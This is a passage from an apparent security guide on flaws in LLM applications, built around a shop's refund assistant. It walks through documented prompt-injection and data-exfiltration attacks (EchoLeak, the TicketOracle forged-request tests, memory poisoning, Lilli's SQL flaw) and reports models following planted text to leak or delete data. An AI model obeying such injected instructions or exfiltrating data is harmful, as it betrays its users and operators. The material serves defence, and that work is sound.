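The ownership rule would still need the customer's login and the order records, as it did at the refund gateway. OpenAI recommends that developers who need checks around every tool call put the validation next to the tool that has the side effect. For the shop, that is the refund tool, whose code can look up order 4417 before issuing a refund.

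## Flaws in tools, authorisation and business rules

The refund tool does not check who placed order 4417 because no developer wrote that lookup. It receives an order number and an amount, confirms that the call came from the assistant's service account, and pays the refund. Its developers treated the model's output as their own command, although a stranger's message can determine what that output contains.

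### From a message to a sink

Security researchers describe such a flaw as a path from a source to a sink. The source is text that an outsider controls. The flaw exists if that text can reach the sink without passing a check that would stop harmful values.

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in a popular open-source agent, which the developers have since fixed. In response to a user's message, the model called a document-search tool with a phrase from that message. The tool passed part of the phrase to a Python function that runs text as code. No code checked the phrase first, so anyone who could chat with the agent could run code on its server.

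Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian sort these paths into eight classes, each named after an older web vulnerability.

| Class | Component that receives the text | What goes wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Database | A query reads or changes records that the user has no right to | Documented |
| Cross-site scripting | Browser displaying the reply | The browser runs a script contained in the reply | Documented |
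| Template injection | Template engine, which fills in pages on the server | The engine executes part of the text as code | Documented |
| Command injection | Tool that runs operating-system commands | The machine runs an extra command | Documented |
| Insecure direct object reference | Record lookup | The application returns somebody else's record | Documented |
| Server-side request forgery | Tool that fetches web addresses | The server contacts an internal system for an outsider | Constructed, then tested |
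| XML external entity injection | Parser for XML, a format for structured documents | The parser opens a file or address named in the document | Constructed |
| Cross-site request forgery | The assistant's stored memory | A hostile web page writes to the memory through a logged-in user's browser | Constructed |

The evidence for these documented flaws varies widely in quality. Academic research by Pedro and colleagues documents the SQL class. In that research, a chatbot's database login could read and change every table, so an outsider could get other users' records by asking for them in plain English. The command-injection case has a CVE number, while the object-reference case comes from one researcher's blog post.

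Unlike attacks in the other classes, those in the last class can begin without the model. A hostile page might store a false note that an attacker's account is the verified one for payments. The note has no effect until the user asks the assistant for payment details, perhaps weeks later, and the model reads it as part of its context.

### The TicketOracle experiment

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application, TicketOracle, to measure how often models would relay a forged request to an internal system. Its assistant answers questions about concerts and has one tool, which fetches any web address and returns the contents to the model. The site also has an administrative interface that can list and delete users. That interface accepts connections only from its own machine, so outsiders can't reach it directly, but the assistant can because it runs on the same machine.

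They tested five scenarios. In the first four, the attacker writes to the assistant directly and supplies the address to fetch.

1. **Port probing.** The assistant contacts a numbered connection point on its own machine, and its reply reveals whether a program is listening there.
2. **Data leak.** The assistant fetches the private list of users and repeats it.
3. **Unauthorised change.** The assistant fetches an address that deletes a record, then reports the deletion.
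4. **Blind change.** The effect on the data is the same, but the address returns nothing, so the researchers confirmed success from a log.
5. **Planted review.** The attacker stores instructions in a concert review. Later, an innocent user asks about the concert and the assistant reads the review.

The researchers ran each scenario ten times on seven models in April 2026, using two versions of the system prompt. The plain version set no limits on addresses. The hardened version listed the permitted addresses and events and told the model to refuse anything else, but no code enforced the list.

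The hardened prompt stopped all four direct attacks on every model. The table gives the number of successes out of ten for the other combinations.

| Model | Port probing, plain | Data leak, plain | Unauthorised change, plain | Blind change, plain | Planted review, plain | Planted review, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
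| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the plain prompt, 143 of the 280 direct attempts succeeded. The application was the same throughout, so the differences between rows come from the models. A company could test this application with GPT-5.2, find nothing, then switch to a cheaper model without changing the application's code and have an assistant that deletes users when strangers ask it to.

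The models' refusals were also a poor substitute for an authorisation check. GPT-oss carried out the unauthorised change in all ten attempts and the blind change in none, although both changes had the same effect on the data. Gemini refused to probe a port but deleted records every time.

A score of zero is limited evidence. Even if the ten attempts were independent, a model that gave in 26% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of scoring zero, since $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. The attempts weren't independent, because all ten took place in one conversation. Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer as the requests repeated, which suggests that earlier refusals influenced later ones.

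Llama's rise from six to ten may be due to new wording in the planted review. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that hardening amplified the attack on that model, but for the hardened test they also added a false claim to the review that the list of permitted addresses had grown. The result still shows that Llama followed a stranger's review over an explicit list in its own system prompt.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model no longer choose the address. The tool would accept a concert's identifier, and ordinary code would check it and build the address. The administrative interface would also require a login. A generic rule against contacting internal addresses would help too, but it has to run on the server itself, because a request from a machine to itself never crosses the company's network boundary. They expect network rules to help much less against flaws such as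 SQL injection and insecure object references, where the damage happens inside the application.

They also looked for ready-made protection in Guardrails AI, a framework with a catalogue of validators for LLM applications. Most of their attack classes had no directly applicable validator. The exception was a SQL validator, which can help against destructive or otherwise forbidden queries. The researchers report no test of the validators, but the gap is plausible because a validator for object references would need data on who owns each object.

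### An order that belongs to somebody else

The refund assistant's first flaw belongs to the object-reference class. The refund tool currently makes these checks:

```
refund(order_id, amount):
    if caller is not the assistant's service account: refuse
    if amount > 100: refuse
    pay(order_id, amount)
```

The stranger's £90 refund passes both checks, because neither provides object-level authorisation.

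Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a real chatbot with almost the same flaw, which Sumit Shah reported in November 2025. The chatbot took an order number from the user's message and passed it to a lookup function, which returned the order without checking who was asking. As a result, the chatbot gave out other customers' email and shipping addresses. The order numbers had a fixed prefix and six digits, so there were at most a million to try, and the chatbot did not limit attempts.

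The shop can correct its tool by searching only among the customer's own orders:

```
refund(session, order_id, amount):
    order = find order where id = order_id
                         and customer = session.customer
    if no order: return "No such order on your account"
    if amount > 100: return "Needs approval"
    pay(order, amount)
```

The model still supplies the order number and the amount, but `session` comes from the customer's login. When the stranger asks about order 4417, the search finds nothing, and the reply is the same as for an order that doesn't exist.

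This check also limits what an indirect injection can do. If the supplier's returns sheet triggers a refund call while the kettle's owner is in the chat, the tool can refund only her own orders. The assistant is still a confused deputy, since the injection might get her an undeserved refund, but the supplier can't direct the payment to an accomplice's order.

The shop has to decide how to handle people without an account. For a guest purchase, the code could email a one-time link to the address on the order and limit the resulting session to that order. Someone who received the kettle as a gift would fail this check and need help from staff.

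### Five refunds on one food mixer

The corrected tool still contains the second flaw. Suppose a customer pays £99 for a food mixer, order 5203, and reports a missing blade. The assistant refunds £99. The next day the customer opens a new chat, reports the same missing blade and gets another £99. After five chats, the shop has refunded £495 on a £99 order.

Every call passes because the order belongs to the customer, the amount is below £100, and the messages contain nothing for a prompt filter to detect. The customer may even be honest, since bank refunds often take several days to arrive and someone still waiting might reasonably ask again.

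The shop has a rule about each refund and needs one about their sum. If $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the refunds on an order and $p$ is the price paid, the tool enforces $r_i \le 100$ for each $i$, which allows a total of up to $100n$. The shop wants

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \le p.$$

A sentence in the system prompt can't reliably enforce this. A new chat starts with a new context, so the model has no information about yesterday's refund unless the application retrieves it. Even then, the model could overlook it. Code can add up the refund records every time:

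```
refund(session, order_id, amount):
    start transaction
    order = find and lock order where id = order_id
                                  and customer = session.customer
    if no order: return "No such order on your account"
    total = refunds already recorded on order + amount
    if amount <= 0 or total > order.paid: return "Refused"
    if total > 100: return "Needs approval"
    record the refund
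    commit
    send payment, labelled with the refund's own number
```

A second refund for the mixer would bring the total refunded to £198, more than the £99 paid, so the tool refuses it. The approval limit now applies to the total refunded as well. Under the old rule, a customer with a £450 order could collect four refunds of £99 without anyone approving them. Now the second one goes to a member of staff for approval.

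Without the lock, a customer with two chats open could be refunded twice, because both calls could read a total of zero before either recorded a refund. If no reply arrives from the payment interface, the application can resend the request with the same payment label, and an interface that checks labels will pay only once. Requiring a positive amount prevents a negative "refund" from lowering the total and making room for another payment.

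The tool would still pay a customer who claimed that each of ten orders had arrived broken. To prevent this, the shop needs a limit per customer, set high enough to allow for someone who really did receive three faulty appliances.

Many existing agents also lack limits on resource use. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes a search for natural-language requests that make agents use excessive resources. The search found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the 20 widely used open-source agents tested. These flaws threaten an agent's availability, and the study didn't cover business rules such as a limit on total refunds. An automated tool can detect runaway resource use in any agent, but it can't identify a fifth refund as wrong without the shop's rule.

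### Flaws in real frameworks and agents

Researchers have searched more systematically for paths to sinks that every application should protect. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) concentrated on sinks that run code. Its tool, LLMSmith, reads the source code of frameworks, the libraries on which developers build LLM applications, and traces which public functions can lead, call by call, to one that executes code.

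LLMSmith found 20 flaws in 11 frameworks. Nineteen let an attacker run code, and one allowed access to files. The frameworks' developers had confirmed 17 of them by the time the paper appeared at a conference in October 2024, and 13 had CVE numbers. The researchers then tested 51 applications, chosen because they looked vulnerable, and successfully attacked 17. Because of how the applications were chosen, this one-third success rate can't be generalised to all LLM applications.

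The 2025 study by Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested agents as they ran, using a tool called AgentFuzz. The tool writes a natural-language request aimed at a particular sensitive function, observes how close the request gets to reaching it, and rewrites the request. AgentFuzz found 34 exploitable flaws in 14 of 20 popular open-source agents, which together contained 828 calls to sensitive functions. Of these flaws, 23 received CVE numbers. Model fees were at most $6.90 per agent, so an attacker could afford the same search.

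Fourteen of the 34 attacks needed prompt-injection techniques to get past the model's instructions or safety training. The other 20 didn't, so a filter that looks for attempts to override instructions has less to detect in them. Liu and colleagues noticed that developers often put a security rule in the prompt when a check in code would have worked. The developers of Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for example, had instructed its planning model to reject requests that posed security risks.

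AgentFuzz probably missed some flaws. The researchers reviewed 83 of the calls it had not flagged and found that an attacker could not reach 78, strict checks protected four, and one was vulnerable. If the remaining calls were vulnerable at the same rate, there would be about ten more flaws, though an estimate based on a single case is unreliable. The paper's 97% detection rate counts only flaws that the researchers knew about.

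Liu and colleagues also ran LLMSmith on the same agents. It found 10 real flaws but also raised 332 false alarms, partly because it could not recognise checks that developers had written for their own applications. A company using such a scanner would need someone who knew the code to help review the alarms.

Other researchers have collected known flaws instead of looking for new ones. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* analyses 221 real vulnerabilities and finds 15 root causes across seven components of an agent. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents 116 vulnerabilities as a test of whether LLM-based methods can repair them.

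### McKinsey's Lilli

An ordinary web flaw can also give an attacker control over the model's instructions. CodeWall, which sells automated security testing, describes a case from February 2026 in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. It directed an AI agent with no login at Lilli, the assistant that staff at the consulting firm McKinsey use to search the firm's research and analyse documents.

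According to CodeWall, Lilli's public documentation listed more than 200 endpoints, addresses where software can send it requests. Twenty-two required no login, and one of these saved users' searches to a database. The code used parameterised queries for the values in each request but pasted the field names directly into the SQL command, so an outsider could alter it. The usual fix is to accept only field names from a fixed list.

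CodeWall says this gave its agent read and write access to the production database, including 46.5 million chat messages. It also reports a missing ownership check that exposed individual employees' search histories. The database also held Lilli's system prompts, so an attacker could have rewritten the assistant's instructions without changing its code, though CodeWall does not claim to have done so.

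McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the company fixed it within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data. The statement doesn't mention the system prompts. CodeWall also reported finding 728,000 files, but a person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files themselves were stored separately and were never at risk.

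D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall did not publish its exact requests, so outsiders cannot verify every count or step. McKinsey confirmed that there was a flaw, but the evidence for its scale comes mostly from CodeWall, which has a product to sell. CodeWall also overstates one danger when it says that a changed prompt leaves no trace in any log. A database can record every write, and a hash check on the prompt would reveal the change.

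CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. CodeWall also tried ZAP, a widely used web scanner, which missed the flaw too. If Price is right, a very old type of flaw survived repeated testing at a company with plenty of money for security.

### Old flaws with known fixes

Lilli supports the objection that LLM applications mostly suffer from old web flaws, which developers already know how to fix. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), a study of GitHub security advisories, also supports it. Code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialisation (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data) dominate the advisories, and the study concludes that LLM software mainly inherits known kinds of weakness.

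The advisories probably make the flaws look more familiar than they are, because they categorise each flaw by the defect in the code, even when an attacker reaches a familiar defect by a new route through a model. A shop would not normally publish an advisory if its refund tool had no limit on totals.

The objection is largely right about the two flaws in the refund assistant. Both would exist if customers filled in a web form with no model involved. The repairs are a database search and an addition, and they work for any model and any wording. A developer can write them without solving prompt injection.

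The model does change who can reach a flaw. In the documented command-injection case, the vulnerable tool ran on a developer's own machine, where an outsider couldn't contact it but the developer's coding assistant could. Text planted in a shared code repository could lead the assistant to add a command when the developer asked for something harmless. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes LLMs as a possible new source of untrusted input for existing sinks. Developers who left a tool unprotected because only trusted software called it now have to check its inputs.

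Parameterised queries, a known fix, also become weaker when the model writes the whole query, because they protect only commands that a developer wrote in advance. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a read-only database login, a list of permitted tables, and code that analyses each query and rejects destructive ones. Those measures would still let the model read another customer's row in a permitted table. The refund assistant can avoid this by using a fixed query for its order search, in which the model fills in the order number and the login session fills in the customer's identity.

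Newer models may reduce the number of successful attacks. When Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried techniques similar to Pedro and colleagues' on the newer models in their study, none worked. But they did not try to improve the prompts, so a determined attacker might do better.

An assistant can also remove a protection that nobody had written down. Suppose the shop's old returns page listed only the customer's own orders and hid the refund button after it was used. Ordinary customers couldn't select someone else's order or claim a refund twice, so the function behind the button didn't need to check for either. When the shop connects that function to a model, a customer can request a refund on any order number, as often as they like. Developers therefore need to put the rules in the function itself, including those that previously existed only in the page layout or the habits of support staff.

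## Data flows that join untrusted text, private data and a way out

Rules inside each tool do not control how data moves between tools. Suppose the shop has corrected both the refund tool and the order search, so that each works only on the logged-in customer's orders. A passage in the supplier's returns sheet could still lead the assistant to look up the kettle owner's address and past orders and email them to the supplier. Both tools' checks would pass, because the search would return only her own orders and the email tool would send one well-formed message.

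### Three features and three approvals

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an outsider steal data through an agent. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists them as:

1. access to private data
2. exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
3. a way to communicate with the outside, which serves as an exfiltration channel

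The refund assistant meets all three, although nobody at the shop decided that it should.

| Feature | Who approved it | Reason | Condition it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order search | Customer service | Staff spend less time looking up orders | Private data |
| Supplier documents | Purchasing | Answers match the supplier's current terms | Untrusted content |
| Email | Operations | Customers get written confirmation | Exfiltration channel |

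Each manager had a good reason. If the supplier documents came last, they probably got the lightest review, because reading a document sends nothing and changes no records. But they would have added untrusted text to a system that already had private data and a way to send it out.

The three features also have to meet in one context. If the model receives the returns sheet at time $t_u$ and the customer's records at $t_p$, and sends an email at $t_e$, the sheet can cause that email to leak the records only if

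$$\max(t_u, t_p) < t_e.$$

The sheet's text can also influence which records the model looks up if the sheet arrives before them. Otherwise, it can exploit only what is already in the context.

One tool can supply all three conditions. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read public issues filed by anyone, read private code, and publish changes. The way out can also be inside the company's systems. In Costello's ServiceNow tests, it was a support ticket that the attacker could open.

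The conditions cover only data theft, so an application that lacks one of the three can still pay an undeserved refund.

According to Willison, vendors usually fix these flaws by closing the way out, which is harder than it sounds. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison describes a flaw in the web-fetching tool of Anthropic's assistant Claude. The tool refused addresses the model made up, but it could follow links on pages it had already fetched. A hostile site could therefore learn private details from the links Claude chose. A choice among 26 links conveys about 4.7 bits, enough for one letter. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links found on fetched pages.

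The claim in Willison's 2025 post that an attacker can "easily" steal data when all three conditions hold now looks too strong for the best models. In June 2026, Willison reported a public challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by emailing an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts worked against three newer Claude models in the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding agent. Those attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and Willison wants more independent confirmation. Another researcher soon reported a different kind of attack on the same mode that worked about 80% of the time.

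The conditions describe what a successful injection can do, and these tests measure how often one succeeds. The shop needs to know both, because a supplier's sheet may enter hundreds of chats.

### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security spent about three months figuring out how Microsoft 365 Copilot worked. In January 2025 they reported EchoLeak, a chain of weaknesses that let an outsider steal company data by sending an employee one email.

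*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The employee asked Copilot a work question that caused it to retrieve the email alongside internal material. Copilot then put private data into an image address in its reply, and her browser requested the image automatically. She didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

| Stage | Control | What it checked | Why the flow passed |
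|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Ordinary email security | Spam and malware | The email was plain text with no malware |
| Copilot takes in the email | Prompt-injection classifier | Whether the text resembled an attack on an AI system | It read like a business request to the employee |
| Copilot takes in internal material | The employee's access rights | Whether she could open each item | She could open all of them |
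| Copilot writes the reply | Link filter | Outside links in formats the filter recognised | The reply used a format it missed |
| The browser loads the image | Content security policy | Whether the image's server was on the approved list | An approved Microsoft Teams service fetched the outside address |
| The employee reads the reply | Her own judgement | Anything odd in the answer | The answer didn't mention the email, and the image merely looked broken |

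Reddy and Gujral assume that ordinary email security was in place. Microsoft could improve the classifier, the link filter and the approved list, but the access check had no defect, because the employee was entitled to read both her email and her files. A stranger's email should not have determined what happened to those files, but no control in the table compared where the text came from with where the data was going.

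Aim demonstrated a working attack, but there is no sign that criminals used it. Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, lists the flaw as not exploited and fully mitigated, requiring no customer action. In the public record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), CISA also lists exploitation as "none". Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk, but that there was no evidence any had been targeted. Customers would have struggled to check for themselves, because the reply concealed its source and the data left through a Microsoft service.

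The repair took five months. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers before the advisory came out on 11 June, but the advisory doesn't describe the changes. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft began removing some links and images from outside content, and reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's answers. The second change keeps untrusted text from being combined with private data and a way out, but the affected answers also ignore useful email from customers and suppliers.

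Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The scores differ partly because Microsoft counted damage beyond the vulnerable component and the database did not. There is no agreed way to score a flaw in which an assistant acts for someone else while staying within its user's permissions.

Reddy and Gujral worked from public information and ran no experiments. Their table of defences is theoretical, although one sentence refers to "our tests". The table also conflicts with their text in one place. They write that keeping unknown senders' email out of answers about internal projects would defeat EchoLeak by design, but the table lists a similar defence as failing to stop the final leak. The text seems right, since an email that never enters the context cannot influence the reply.

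The paper also calls earlier attacks largely theoretical, but *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a very similar attack chain in the same product. A researcher found it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. That attack also began with an email and took data from the inbox, but the victim had to click a link. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (2025), Willison treats EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products.

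Copilot had more such flaws after the fix. SearchLeak, which appears in Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), followed a year later, and OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records another that Microsoft patched in August 2026. Both attacks started from a crafted web address, so filtering incoming email would not have been enough to stop them.

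### How retrieval loses access rights

EchoLeak worked even though Copilot respected the employee's access rights. Many companies build their own document search, and there the rights can disappear altogether. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, which works like this:

1. A program splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
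3. The program stores the vectors and passages in an index.
4. When a question arrives, the application turns it into a vector $q$ and compares it with each passage's vector $c$, commonly by cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q, c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert c \rVert}$$

5. The application puts the $k$ passages with the highest scores into the model's context.

The formula has no term for who wrote a passage or who may read it. The operating system checked the reader's rights whenever somebody opened a file in the original folder. The indexing program normally runs under an account that can read every folder, and the index contains only the text unless a developer also copies the permissions. Copied permissions become outdated if they change between refreshes. If the index refreshes nightly, an employee who leaves the refunds team at 10 a.m. can still search its notes until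 that night.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that several early vector databases had no login. It also cites a 2023 result that a vector can be turned back into most of its original text, so a thief who copies only the vectors can recover much of the documents' text.

Suppose a customer asks the refund assistant what happens if a kettle's lid cracks, and the application retrieves three passages. The scores are invented.

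| Passage | Written by | Who may read it | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns sheet, cracked lids | Supplier | Everyone | 0.86 |
| Note on another customer's cracked lid | Refunds team | Refunds team | 0.83 |
| Refund policy, damaged goods | Shop | Everyone | 0.79 |
| Kettle manual, care of the lid | Supplier | Everyone | 0.74 |

Without a permission check, the note about the other customer goes into the context. If the application removes passages the user isn't allowed to read before ranking, the manual takes the note's place. This protects the other customer, but the supplier has now written two of the three passages, because the check only covers who may read a text and not whether its author can be trusted.

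*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) measured the permission problem for items in an assistant's shared memory, which uses the same kind of search. When the search ignored permissions, 82,266 of 100,000 contexts contained at least one forbidden item, and those contexts contained 2.7 on average. When the system checked permissions before ranking, none of 200,000 contexts contained one. That result follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the code implemented it correctly.

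The stricter search also raised the share of relevant, permitted items in the top five by about 0.30 compared with the unrestricted search, presumably because forbidden items no longer took up places. The shop would therefore have little reason to skip the check for the sake of better results.

Evidence on checking permissions after the search is less consistent. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which checking afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, filtering after the search let no forbidden item into the final context. The studies may have measured exposure at different points in the process. Text that a filter later removes has still passed through the application, where a log or an error message could reveal it. Checking permissions before the search avoids this risk.

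The survey also cites a test in which a database that checked access rights row by row cut leaks between customers from 0.2% of queries to none in 1,000. According to the survey, leaks return when the permission records are incomplete or when software has to infer permissions from ordinary text.

Databases need finer checks than document folders. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates the rights to ask about a particular person, use a data source and see a field, and puts all three checks outside the model. Checks also need to run before the assistant asks a clarifying question. If a stranger asks about "the Okafor order" and the assistant replies "Do you mean the one in Leeds or the one in York?", it has revealed two customers' locations before running any query on their orders.

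### Outside text that becomes internal

The shop could give the supplier's text less weight, or exclude outside documents from chats that involve private records. Both measures depend on knowing which text came from outside, and assistants can make that hard to tell.

In July 2026, Willison reported on a flaw that Håkon Måløy had found in Copilot for Word. Hidden instructions in a source document could influence what Copilot wrote in an employee's new draft, and Copilot could copy the instructions into it. The draft, now under a colleague's name, could then affect further documents, even if someone had deleted the source document. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before publication, but no mitigation covered the whole class of attack.

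A weekly summary of supplier terms would create the same problem for the refund assistant. An employee might ask the assistant to write the summary and save it in the shop's own folder. If a rule marked everything in that folder as trusted, that would include any instruction carried over from the supplier's sheet.

### Memory that acts in a later session

Some assistants keep notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat their preferences. After a session, the application saves facts or summaries. Before a later session, it retrieves the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the context.

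Suppose the refund assistant has such a memory, shared across the shop. On Monday it reads the supplier's sheet while helping a customer, then saves a note that refund confirmations should also go to an address from the sheet. On Thursday a different customer gets a refund, and the assistant sends the supplier a copy of her confirmation.

| | Untrusted document in the session | Email to the supplier | What the prompt filter could score |
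|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Yes | No | The supplier's sheet, but no harmful action |
| Thursday | No | Yes | An ordinary refund request and a note from the assistant's own memory |

A company might separate its sessions so that none combines an untrusted document with private data and a way to send data out. Shared memory defeats that separation, because a note saved in one session carries the document's influence into another.

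*Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured how often such attacks work from start to finish. An attack has to pass three steps, so its success rate is

$$P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

Invented rates of 90%, 70% and 60% would multiply to about 38%. In the study, when the later request was related to the planted note, attacks on what the model wrote succeeded 41.0% to 73.9% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks on the actions it took succeeded 3.0% to 66.0% of the time. For unrelated requests, the rates were at most 1% and 5%. A planted note about refund emails would therefore rarely affect the assistant's answers about kettle sizes, and a tester who asked only about kettle sizes would probably find nothing wrong.

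The study also tried to plant notes in publicly available assistants. It succeeded in 24 of 25 cases on both ChatGPT and Claude, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi. These figures count only whether the note was saved, not whether it later caused harm. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that earlier work reported planting a note in over 95% of attempts, but largely in idealised or controlled settings, which is a reason for caution about such research.

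High accuracy on ordinary tasks is no evidence that an agent can resist poisoned memory. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten agents were 91% to 97% accurate with clean memory, but poisoned memory shifted 55% to 67% of their responses towards the attacker's target. Notes from tools or other agents did more damage than notes from users, so checking only what users type would miss the more dangerous sources.

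An agent's design affects the risk. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents and found Hermes much more vulnerable than OpenClaw. Hermes loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the model calls a search tool. The study also identifies permissive rules about what an agent may save as a cause, so automatic loading may not explain all of the difference.

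An assistant can also save a false permission to memory without an attacker's involvement. A manager might write "refund this customer in full, just this once", and the assistant might save "the manager approves full refunds". *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested a filter that kept a record of permission only if it cited a person who could grant it. The filter removed most false records, but missed those that named the right person and distorted what that person had allowed. In 60 trials using 30 of the remaining false records, agents took 58 unauthorised actions, compared with none in 60 trials with accurate memory. The researchers chose cases where the memory was already wrong, so the result measures how much agents rely on false records, not how often such records occur.

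### Logs that look normal one at a time

On the Monday and the Thursday, every component of the refund assistant writes an unremarkable log entry. The same is true when the whole leak happens in one chat:

| Component | Log entry | Why it looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Document store | The assistant read the kettle returns sheet | It does so for most kettle refunds |
| Order database | The service account read one customer's orders | They belong to the customer in the chat |
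| Mail server | The assistant sent one email | It sends one after every refund |

A legitimate request can produce the same log entries. A customer might ask the assistant to email her order history to her accountant, whose address is as unfamiliar to the mail server as the supplier's. The shop allows this email but forbids the one to the supplier because of where each address came from, which none of the three logs records.

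Tracing connects the log entries by giving each request an identifier that every component writes in its log. The shop can then see that the sheet, the orders and the email belonged to the same chat, and in what order they appeared. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping logs of prompts, sources and outgoing data for investigations. For the refund assistant, the most useful addition would be to log the origin of each tool argument, such as whether the recipient's address came from the customer's account or from the model.

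An alert that fires whenever a trace shows all three conditions would be useless. If the assistant handles 300 refunds a day, and for each one reads a supplier's document, searches the orders and sends a confirmation, the alert would fire 300 times a day. The shop could instead alert only when the model supplies an address that is not on the customer's account. If three honest customers a day ask for copies to go elsewhere, staff would have three alerts to check, plus any real leak. But whoever writes that alert has to know where the shop's confirmations should go.

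A complete trace shows that the model had both the sheet and the orders in its context when it wrote the address, but it doesn't prove that the sheet caused the email. If the address appears word for word in the sheet and nowhere else, it's easy to infer that the sheet was the source. If the model has paraphrased an instruction from one of 20 documents, an investigator may have to rerun the request leaving out one document at a time, and sampling can change the result between runs.

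Some of the evidence of an attack may be in another company's logs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's research agent that could let an email lead the agent to send inbox data to an attacker. The request came from the agent's servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring of its computers, and the employer would need records from OpenAI to trace it. OpenAI fixed the flaw, and the paper treats it as a demonstration rather than an attack on real victims.

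Tracing across sessions also requires a history for each memory note. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracks this history for five memory systems and 155 sequences of tasks. The test adds hostile text to one tool result, then compares the memory before and after that session to find the notes that contain the text. In later sessions, it records whether the agent retrieves one of those notes or a newer note that has picked up the same content. All five systems were susceptible, though the effects varied considerably.

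If the shop deletes Monday's original note on Friday, the instruction may survive in a newer note, such as a summary the assistant wrote on Thursday. Yang and colleagues can find such copies because they know the hostile text in advance and use a language model to look for its meaning. The shop wouldn't know what to look for, so whenever its application saves a note, it would have to record which documents and earlier notes were in the context.

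Those records have to last as long as the memory does. If the shop deletes its traces after 30 days but keeps notes for a year, a note from January can redirect an email in June, months after the shop deleted the record linking that note to the supplier's sheet. Keeping traces longer also creates a risk, because they contain customers' orders and the supplier's text. An agent that reviews them would face the same problem as the one that read Cloudflare's firewall log.

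## Controls built into the application and what they leave open

Records of where a note came from help an investigator after a customer's data has gone to the supplier. The shop's developers can use the same information earlier, to decide what the assistant may do after it reads the supplier's text.

### Privileges that drop with the text

David C cites a simple rule for this, from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. If the context contains text from several parties, the cautious reading is that the model keeps only the privileges they all share:

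$$P = P_{\text{customer}} \cap P_{\text{supplier}}$$

A customer of the shop may look up her own orders and claim refunds on them, and the supplier may do neither. The refund assistant would therefore lose these functions:

| Function | With the customer's message in the context | With the supplier's sheet there too |
|---|---|---|
| Search everyone's orders | Lost | Lost |
| Look up the customer's own orders | Kept | Lost |
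| Refund one of those orders, within the shop's rules | Kept | Lost |
| Email the customer's own address | Kept | Lost |
| Email any other address | Lost | Lost |
| Answer questions about the returns terms | Kept | Kept |

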